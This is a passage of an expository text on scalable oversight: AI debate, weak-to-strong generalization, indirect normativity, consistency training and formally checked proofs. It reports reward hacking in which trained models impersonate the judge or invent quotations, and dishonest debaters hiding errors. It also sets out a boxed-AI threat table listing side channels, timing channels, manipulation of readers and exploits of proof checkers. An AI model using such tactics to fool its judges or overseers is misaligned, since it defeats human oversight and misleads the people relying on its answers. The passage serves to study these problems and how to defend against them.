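These models were not being trained on the outcome. Training makes the judge's job harder, because it rewards whatever convinces the judge, whether or not it is true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy. When the model presented its solutions alone, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the true answers instead reached 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

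The improvement at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy lasted, because people without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it earned its reward by persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, and late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. When the researchers weakened the judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. They also discuss a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse. They suspect that the easier problems in that study account for some of the difference.

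Debate has another weakness, which a cleverer judge would not remove. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges (*Debate update*, 2020), they found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that contains a fatal error nobody can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might limit amplification too.

For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. The honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which range contains one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but the honest one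 can't win by challenging a range.

The debaters could instead write out every step for the judge, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach something a person can check. The prover gets a higher reward if the estimate was far off and the prover correctly said whether it was too high or too low.

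Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a false claim that it can't locate.

The new rules also reject some correct arguments because their conclusions change too easily when supporting claims are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A conclusion that needs all ten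 of its supporting claims to be true has a ρ of 10. Mathematical proofs tend to be like this, while conclusions from many pieces of independent evidence are often closer to the drug example.

Their theorem shows that an honest prover can win with a stable enough argument, and that a good estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning even when the argument is unstable. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability. This is the best answer so far to obfuscation, but it is far from practical. The bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each additional claim in a split, so ten claims would multiply it by about a billion. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover also shrinks quickly. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of splitting, it is only 1/4,096 out of a maximum of 1. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the good estimator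 it proves to exist.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns tried leaving the overseer as weak as before. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker teacher's labels, in the hope that it will do better than the teacher. The team used small models to stand in for human teachers:

1. Train a weak model on correct labels.
2. Have it label new questions, mistakes included.
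3. Train a strong model on those labels.
4. Compare the strong model with an identical one trained on correct labels.

The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. Burns's team used a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4, and added a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's own confident answers. The student performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

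This works only if the strong model already has a good idea of the right answer and learns to give it more readily than it learns the teacher's mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often know more than they express. For example, they can often estimate whether their own answers are right.

Results vary a lot between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with GPT-2 as the teacher and an added confidence term, students recovered 61% of the gap on science questions, 27% on common-sense questions and −11% on yes-or-no reading questions, meaning the student ended up worse than its teacher on the last task. Using the weak labels selectively, guided by a classifier that estimates what the strong model knows, raised these figures to 65%, 35% and 15%.

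*Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right, and trains the student only on those. It reports results almost as good as training on correct labels. This is encouraging for a chain in which each generation of models teaches the next, but the first teachers would be people, and nobody can read their internal activity in this way.

The method is also fragile when the questions change, as they do for an overseer who needs help with unfamiliar ones. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that with the simple version, the student often does worse than its teachers when it faces different kinds of data. They got much better results by training the student with several teachers and learning how much weight to give each one.

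A more basic objection is that these experiments may be too easy. A strong model is unlikely to have learned the peculiar mistakes of a small model, but it has learned human mistakes very well from the large amount of human writing in its training data. If people are the teachers, the model may easily learn to predict what they would say and become a human simulator. Burns's team recognized this difference between small models and people as teachers.

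*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the objection seriously. It tested methods for getting true answers out of Llama models when nobody can label the hard questions. Some methods train on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and others use no labels at all. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods picked out their political leaning instead, because it was more prominent to the model. The methods also did worse when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the answers. No method was reliable. The models were fairly small, and many of the methods read their internal activity, so the results don't transfer directly to a powerful black-box system. But they do show that a model can have the information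 to answer correctly and still answer according to something more prominent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to avoid the human simulator. During training, the model learns how evaluators of varying quality, from poor to good, judge answers. Users then ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This is attractive because the model no longer has to treat one flawed evaluator as the standard. But if training included no ideal evaluator, the builders are again relying on the model to extrapolate correctly, this time from worse evaluators to an ideal one.

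### Questioning the answerer

An overseer can also test an answerer's consistency by asking separate copies related questions, which is impossible with a human expert. An expert remembers earlier answers and can make later ones agree with them, but a fresh copy of the box has no memory of the earlier conversation. The overseer can ask one copy whether all nine late reviews will arrive by Friday and another whether any will still be missing. If the first gives a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.4, at least one is wrong, since the two should add up to 1. This test catches careless answers, but a human simulator would pass it if the person it imitates would be consistent.

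Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, used cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting vague words. A debater may call a method "reliable" and decide what that means only after hearing the objections. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask for the definition from a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. That copy hasn't heard the objections, so it can't adjust its definition to avoid them.

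Comparing separately trained models can show an overseer where to investigate. Yudkowsky described an extreme version that Christiano had once suggested, in which builders train a million predictors, hope that at least one is faithful, and consult real people when the predictors disagree. Yudkowsky estimated that catching the dishonest ones might take 14 million samples, each of a person thinking for a day. Christiano thought far fewer would be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons.

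Running several models is affordable, but they may all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven judges. After a debate, groups of people with weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, but groups of language models did not improve significantly, even with more judges. Agreement between several copies of a box is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of people.

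How an answer is presented also affects how well the overseer can check it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites a study in which people avoided relying too heavily on a model when they saw its evidence but not its verdict. In another study, seeing the model's answers made people rely on it too much in the cases where it was least confident and human help was most needed. A conference chair who checks the approval loop should therefore read the reasons for and against an action, and rate the action, before looking at the box's predicted rating.

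## Can a box that estimates mathematical truth be told what a user wants?

The approval loop relies on phrases such as "the user", which a math intuition module can't interpret. This module is the formal answerer that returns probabilities. In Arbital's post on question-answering, Christiano treats it as the worst case among answerers, so if builders can steer it, they can steer the others too. He assumes only that the module is Hugh-level and that its language is at least as expressive as mathematical notation.

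Developers who use such a box have to define mathematically what the user wants, but nobody has to be able to calculate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which criticizes Christiano's approach, compares such a definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count them, but the prime number theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime. Christiano hoped that a good enough box could also estimate the result of a deliberation that nobody could run.

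### Three steps from notation to a decision

As in the approval loop, the program makes only yes-or-no choices. Before each one, it asks which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length. Christiano turns this question into mathematics in three steps:

1. **Define the user.** The builders record what a person saw and how they responded, and specify a rule for learning a model from these examples.
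2. **Define the deliberation.** They describe a simple simulated setting in which the model of the user can think for as long as it likes.
3. **Ask for the verdict.** The deliberation ends with a 0 or a 1. The program asks the box how likely a 1 is and takes whichever option is more probable.

The examples might be everything a conference chair read and typed over several months. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano recalls an early version of the rule, which picks the simplest model that fits the observed behaviour. The rule defines that model even though no practical method would find it.

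While deliberating, the simulated chair might become smarter, found new branches of science, simulate a whole civilization or trace the consequences of each option in detail. They could also direct the program to rewrite its own code. The builders don't need to settle deep philosophical questions in advance, because they leave them to the deliberation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. The builders describe a process that would work out what is good, instead of describing what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version:

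U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

Christiano (2012) wrote the idea out in full in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He didn't consider it an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

### Why only a better answerer could do better

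Christiano proved that this design makes the best possible use of the box, in the sense that if any rival program would produce a better expected outcome by the user's considered judgment, then there is a set of questions on which the rival is right more often.

The proof needs the simplifying assumption that the user, after deliberating, gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then reaches a verdict by choosing between the two options at random. The better option is more likely to be chosen, by the difference between their utilities. If one option leads to an outcome with utility 0.6 and the other to an outcome with utility 0.5, the user picks them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45.

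Suppose there are two decisions, and A and B would choose differently each time.

| First choice | Second choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 0.5 |
| B's | A's | 0.6 |
| B's | B's | 0.7 |

At the first decision, the user compares the two options assuming that A will make the second decision either way. B's option leads to 0.6 and A's to 0.5, so the verdict matches B's choice with probability 0.55 and A's with probability 0.45. If B makes the first choice, then at the second decision B's option leads to 0.7 and A's to 0.6, so the probabilities are again 0.55 and 0.45.

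The gaps in accuracy add up to

(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The 0.6 cancels, as every intermediate value does in a longer series, so the gaps always add up to B's total advantage. We can get the set of questions that the theorem guarantees by running B and picking one of its decisions at random. In this example, B is right on 55% of these questions and A on 45%.

The rival can also be a human. If the chair would get a better outcome by making all the choices personally, the chair would be right more often than the box on those questions, which the box's contract rules out. So the program must do at least as well as the chair would, by the chair's own considered judgment. This is close to the standard Christiano set with Hugh.

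However, the guarantee is sensitive to small errors in the box. If the box is right 0.01 percentage points less often than the chair, the gaps could add up to 0.24 over the 2,400 choices in a short email, almost a quarter of the utility scale. A contract that allows even a tiny average shortfall may therefore guarantee very little about a long task.

### A standard nobody can check

The theorem also uses the deliberation's verdict as the standard. If the simulated chair goes mad after a thousand years, the program does what the mad chair would choose. Christiano admitted that nobody can run the deliberation to check whether the definition is reasonable. He limited the approval loop to a few hours of thought because longer reflection might change people, but this deliberation has no such limit.

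The model of the user could also be wrong from the start. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes several ways a search for the shortest program that specifies a person's behaviour could go wrong. If the universe has a short description, the best specification may essentially be a description of the universe, which tells the builders nothing about the person alone. The program may also describe a world in which a more powerful agent is simulating the person and can control what they appear to say.

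*What is paul-boxing?* later argued that people are easier to specify than critics fear. A slightly damaged simulation of a brain makes bad predictions, so a few more observations rule it out. This is a good answer to the worry about accidental damage, but it doesn't help against an agent that reproduces the recorded behaviour on purpose and behaves differently later.

Even a faithful model might reach a bad verdict if it searched too widely. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Christiano's proposal inspired, warns that some terrible possible worlds would meet whatever criteria the searchers used. An unconstrained search would eventually find these worlds, and anyone who inspected them closely would be attracted to them.

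Christiano thought the design was more likely to succeed than to fail malignantly, and that if it failed, it would probably just not work. This is plausible if the box can't work out what the definition implies, because its answers would be close to random and the program would do nothing coherent. It is less reassuring if the box can work this out well but the definition specifies something other than what the user wants.

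Another approach is to examine why people make the judgments they do. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines a goal built from mathematical models of human brains. It derives a rational utility function from each brain, then combines these functions using a social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's interests. In principle, this could separate people's values from their mistakes. In Arbital's review of the steering problem, Christiano found the general approach intuitively promising but couldn't see how to make it work. Even with a perfect model of a person and unlimited time to think, he didn't know what algorithm could tell that a particular statement was an error.

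### Considered judgment in sessions of a few days

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano replaced the single enormous deliberation with many short ones. A person has a few days to answer a question. They can write programs, run experiments or consult a friend. They can also ask an oracle, J, any other question and get an immediate answer.

Let R(J) stand for the answers that the person reaches with J's help. J is the person's considered judgment if

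J = R(J),

so that further reflection leaves the answers unchanged. To find out whether White can win a chess game, for example, the person asks J about the position after each possible move. The person would answer those questions in the same way, until the positions reach checkmate and the answer is obvious. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in mathematics, guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided it may answer at random.

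Satisfying the equation doesn't guarantee that J is any good. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, because they wouldn't know which questions to ask. Christiano thought adults with a few days probably do know enough, but he had no proof. J could also satisfy the equation by giving the same answer to every question, if reading that answer led people to repeat it for whatever they were working on. Christiano considered this extreme case unlikely, since people can answer some questions directly. He also expected careful checking to remove errors faster than new ones appeared.

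Short sessions have the advantage that builders can actually hold them. Christiano proposed using a powerful predictor as J and having a real person answer about 1% of the questions, to provide both training data and a test. His first version drew the training questions at random. Nearly all random questions are meaningless, so a predictor could get 99.999% of them right and still be wrong about every question that mattered. In his revised version, the predictor generates training questions like the ones it would face in use.

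### Training the module to be consistent

A math intuition module has no such supply of real answers. Builders can train it on statements they can check, but then they face the generalization gap on all the others. Arbital's *Learning and logic* considers two ways around this gap and rejects both. If the builders train the box on their best guesses about hard statements, it learns to predict their guesses. If they program the rules of logic by hand, the box reasons clumsily. For example, a reasoner that knows the order of three objects should picture them on a line instead of listing every inequality.

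Christiano tentatively proposes a game between two learners. The guesser assigns probabilities to statements, and the challenger earns a reward for finding statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The challenger can make four kinds of challenge. In the examples, P is the guesser's probability and the numbers are invented.

| Challenge | Rule | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Split a statement into two cases | P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) | 0.7 for "the program outputs 1", but 0.3 for "it outputs 1 within a million steps" and 0.2 for "it outputs 1 later" |
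| Add an instance of a general claim | P(φ, and φ for the case t) = P(φ) | 0.9 for "f(x) is even for every x", but 0.6 for "f(x) is even for every x, and f(12) is even" |
| Restate a statement in an obviously equivalent way | P(φ) = P(ψ) | 0.8 for "a and b", but 0.5 for "b and a" |
| Cite an observed fact | P(φ) = 1 | 0.95 for a fact already observed to be true |

Separate copies of the guesser assign the probabilities. The penalty is the distance from these probabilities to the nearest consistent set, measured by KL divergence. Training rewards the challenger for increasing the penalty in the next round and the guesser for reducing it.

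If the challenger only cites observed facts, the game is ordinary supervised learning. The other challenges extend the game to statements nobody has checked. For example, the challenger can force the guesser to be right about the result of a long computation by taking it through the computation one step at a time.

The guesser can also learn principles that aren't in the rules, such as mathematical induction. Suppose it is confident that some property holds for 0, and that if the property holds for any number it also holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. The challenger can expose this failure of induction by repeatedly halving the range. After about 20 halvings, it finds two neighbouring numbers where the guesser's beliefs conflict.

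The guesser can never pass every possible challenge. If it did, it would have what logicians call a coherent distribution. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that such a distribution gives probability 1 to the true output of every computation that eventually finishes. The guesser would therefore already assign probability 1 to the actual outcome of the user's deliberation. Any real module can only be approximately consistent.

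Training would therefore make the guesser consistent only on the kinds of questions where the challenger looks for inconsistencies. The challenger might spend years correcting estimates about the digits of large numbers and never correct the ones relevant to what the chair wants. Christiano called this the scheme's most important deficiency and said that "without correcting it, the whole thing is useless."

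He suggested rewarding the challenger more for errors in statements that the guesser rates as closely related to the target question. But a guesser that is wrong about the target may also be wrong about what is related to it. He also considered training a separate function to estimate relevance, or favouring errors in simple statements. He had no principled reason to expect any of these to work.

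Another weakness is that the game accepts only strict logical inconsistencies. A human mathematician may have good statistical reasons to doubt a statement, but the challenger can't turn them into a violation of the four rules. Having people judge the challenges instead would allow many more kinds of argument, but a powerful challenger would then have a reason to deceive the judges, like the debaters in the last section.

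### Estimating facts that nobody has worked out

Even without the training problem, it isn't obvious what probability a good reasoner should give to an unproved mathematical statement. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners know all the consequences of what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should presumably give it a probability of about 10%.

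Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it isn't. Suppose two statements can't both be true, but their shares cost 70 and 60 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.30 and will have to pay out at most $1. They require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They found an algorithm that meets this requirement and proved that it learns many patterns long before it can prove the individual statements. For instance, if there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, it gives each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10%.

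Like Christiano's challenger, the traders put pressure on inconsistent beliefs. The algorithm is good evidence that such pressure can produce sensible probabilities, at least in the long run. But Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical", partly because it may take extremely long to learn. It also can't concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision, so the relevance problem remains even in the best theory of this kind.

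Mathematicians can form reasonable opinions about unproved statements. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that they do this by estimating how likely it is that there is a reason for the statement to be true. This works because surprising statements are rarely true by accident. But the principle holds only for sufficiently natural statements, and "this simulated chair eventually outputs 1" doesn't look like one. A box might still have good grounds for an estimate if it could use what it knows about people. Christiano expected data about the world to help with purely logical questions, as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

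Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a different habit of mathematicians. Unless they know of a connection between two quantities, they assume that there isn't one and estimate the average of the product as the product of the averages:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

The chance that two distant digits of π are both 7 can be estimated as 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If somebody finds a connection between the digits, the estimate changes. Christiano and colleagues propose a "heuristic estimator" to make this kind of reasoning precise.

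*Competing with sampling* describes the more specific goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to in 2025, which was to beat random sampling at estimating what a neural network will do. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, uses a number problem to explain how ARC's kind of estimator differs from sampling. Each number below 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and their average score is 0.1. A sampler would estimate an average of 0.1 for the whole range. ARC's kind of estimator starts from an average of zero and treats each unchecked number as independent of the checked ones, so it estimates only about 0.0000001.

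This is relevant to the math intuition module because the estimator doesn't depend on unchecked cases resembling checked ones, an assumption that fails across the generalization gap. The estimator can still be badly wrong if the scores are connected in a way nobody has noticed. ARC hopes that an argument always exists that would reveal such a connection and correct the estimate, but the researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet know how to express these arguments in general.

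ARC would also need something to align a model to. The researcher asks for a mathematically defined function, which may be slow and impractical, that scores how good a model's outputs or states of the world are. Christiano's definition of considered judgment has this form. The researcher prefers a more modest version, in which the AI helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. This version would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better, which the researcher considers a real technical problem. They call this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

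## What can be built from a box that only returns checked proofs?

Unlike a math intuition module, which gives probabilities without evidence, the other kind of formal answerer returns proofs that its user can check without trusting it. Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare checking a proof to confirming that something is a needle, which is far easier than finding it in a haystack. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

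The guarantee works in only one direction. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the box was trying to do. If the box returns nothing, the theorem may be false, its proof may be too hard to find, or the box may have found a proof and withheld it.

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a less strict version of this box, a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person. One reader objected that people are poor judges of evidence. If they ask for a plan to stop climate change, they will get one that convinces them but may not work. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, but it only works on questions that somebody has turned into mathematics.

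### From an answerer on the Moon to a single bit

Yudkowsky imagined an argument about how much a builder loses by accepting that limit. In it, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Each time Bob finds a way it could do harm, Alice adds another restriction.

| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Its goals may be wrong, and "do nothing but answer questions" is hard to define formally |
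| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | The currents in its circuits also affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | It can send extra information through the timing of its answers |
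| Its builders control the timing and ask which of two policies is better | It may pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI |
| It tries to prove a theorem chosen in advance, and a checker outputs only 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it | This might really be safe, but it is useless |

The last design is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says such a box would have saved his own field, the mathematics of AI safety, perhaps a month over its whole history, because most of the work is thinking up the right theorems. Alice then proposes letting the box suggest theorems. Bob replies that it could then smuggle a dangerous idea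 into the design of future AIs.

Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Relevant limited AI*, treat this as an open problem. They ask for a task that an AI this limited could do and that would help prevent a catastrophe. They know of no plan that would save the world if people could tell which theorems were provable. They add that building only provability oracles wouldn't help, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stop everyone from building other kinds of AI.

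Saving the world is a much higher standard than Christiano's. A box can be a useful part of an assistant without meeting it, as long as its user knows which theorems to ask for.

### A proof nobody had time to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later, far too soon for anyone to have read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

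1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the code has 175,187 modules and relies on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One of the independent checkers went through the whole proof in under half an hour.

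The proof shows that people can rely on a result of this size without trusting whoever, or whatever, produced it. It doesn't answer Bob's question, because knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. Alpöge also published all 17 million lines of the proof, whereas Alice's design would have kept one bit and destroyed the rest. The Lean and Mathlib communities hope that mathematicians will now explain the new ideas in the proof.

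As a precaution, the people who checked the proof ran the final checks on an inert copy, in which any malicious code hidden in the original could not run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes similar precautions with Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on a computer.

### Can the box fool the checker?

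The argument for trusting the result depends on the checker having no bugs. Yudkowsky and alexei would hide the checker's exact code from the oracle so that it can't search the code for bugs. Lean's developers publish their code and rely on many independent checkers instead, since a proof that exploits a bug in one will probably fail in another.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes growing doubts about that approach. For years, few serious bugs had turned up in Lean's checkers, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any AI try this without being asked, but he thought the only real fix was a checker that had itself been proved never to accept a false statement.

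His first attempt, which he began in July 2026 with help from Anthropic's model Claude, justified each step of a proof again in a simpler system based on set theory, but it was too slow for practical use. A later checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody still has to check the proof about con-leche, and set theory has to be consistent. But mathematicians can examine these assumptions, unlike the motives of a powerful AI.

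### Mathematics with and without a check

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal AI model. About 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

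That is weak evidence that checking catches errors. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the result could easily be chance. One day was also too short to find most errors in hundreds of papers. A better reason to trust the checked results is that the checker would reject a proof broken by a sign error.

Lean code attached to a paper may not check the paper's main claim. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the main results had all been checked, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

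Some mathematicians already wait for software to check their proofs before they publish. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster announced three results about the equations of fluid flow after the proof checker Lean had verified them, and held back a fourth because its check had not finished, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports.

### Proving the wrong thing

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the user meant. Any mismatch between the two is called the specification gap.

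Suppose a user wants a program that shrinks files to save disk space and can later restore them exactly. They ask the box for the program and a proof that

for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x.

If a user asks for a file compression program but forgets to say that the compressed files should be smaller, the box returns a program that leaves every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing. The proof takes one line and the checker accepts it.

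So they add a requirement that compress(x) be shorter than x for every file x. No program can meet this requirement and still restore every file. There are eight possible three-bit files but only seven shorter ones, including the empty file, so at least two of the eight would have to shrink to the same file, and the program couldn't restore both.

The user wants a program that shrinks the kinds of files people store. To state this formally, they need a mathematical description of those files. If the description covers only text and the user's disk is full of photographs, the program won't free up space, even though the proof is valid.

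Mathematicians make similar mistakes, but theirs are often easier to notice. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives an attempt to state it in Lean that allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this statement is false and has no valid proof. By contrast, leaving a requirement out of a software specification makes the proof easier.

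This matters when the statement is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that it had been proved. That is reasonable for a theorem that gives a complete list, since a wrong definition would probably make it false. The same argument would be a bad reason to trust a software specification, because the program that leaves files unchanged also had a proof.

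The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because its formal statement was short, public and independent of whoever would later prove it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people added the statement to Mathlib before the proof existed. Few users have a statement like this for their own requests. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, warn that formalizing everything in a rush could do lasting damage if done badly.

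### Software with proofs

Bob complained that safety researchers rarely know which theorem they want. Software engineers are better placed because they often know what a program should do before they write it. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) suggested using mathematical oracles to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. They also warned that a larger AI could exploit flaws in such an oracle to manipulate its users, which is a good reason to check the oracle's proofs.

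This has become much more practical. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026, *Lean*), described in a March 2026 talk how a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. The AI had no special training in proving theorems, and de Moura said nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

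Companies also use proofs in working products. Amazon's cloud division has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may do what. According to Lean's website, its engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the production code on many inputs and compare the results, so the evidence that the product behaves like the proven model comes from testing.

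Proofs are a promising way to enforce rules about what an assistant can access, because an engineer can state these rules without defining what is good for the user. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that data can leave only as the rules allow. Few engineers have had the skills to write such proofs, but AI coding agents may make them easy enough to write for wide use. An assistant that runs a conference could then be provably unable to open the reviewers' private files. It could still send the reviewers a threatening email, since it has permission to use email.

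Turning a user's request into a formal statement remains the harder part. Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate checker verifies (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). The checker can catch errors in the proof but not in the translation. In mathematics, an expert can often compare the formal statement with the original, but a conference chair who asks for "a fair schedule" would find it much harder to judge whether two pages of logic means the same thing.

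Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI produce cases in which two possible specifications disagree. In the compression example, it could show the user a program that leaves files unchanged and ask whether they would accept it. The user can answer without reading any logic. But the method only finds omissions that one of the candidate specifications covers, and a deceptive box could hide an omission by withholding the case that would reveal it.

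### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from software to an AI's effects on the world, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. They want this partly because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Their design has three parts, which they apply to several examples. One is an AI that proposes DNA sequences for a laboratory to make.

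| Part | What it does | For the DNA laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world | How the structure of molecules relates to disease |
| Safety specification | Says which effects are acceptable | No sequences that people could use to make pathogens or toxins |
| Verifier | Proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't | A proof that the risk from a sequence is below a cautious limit |

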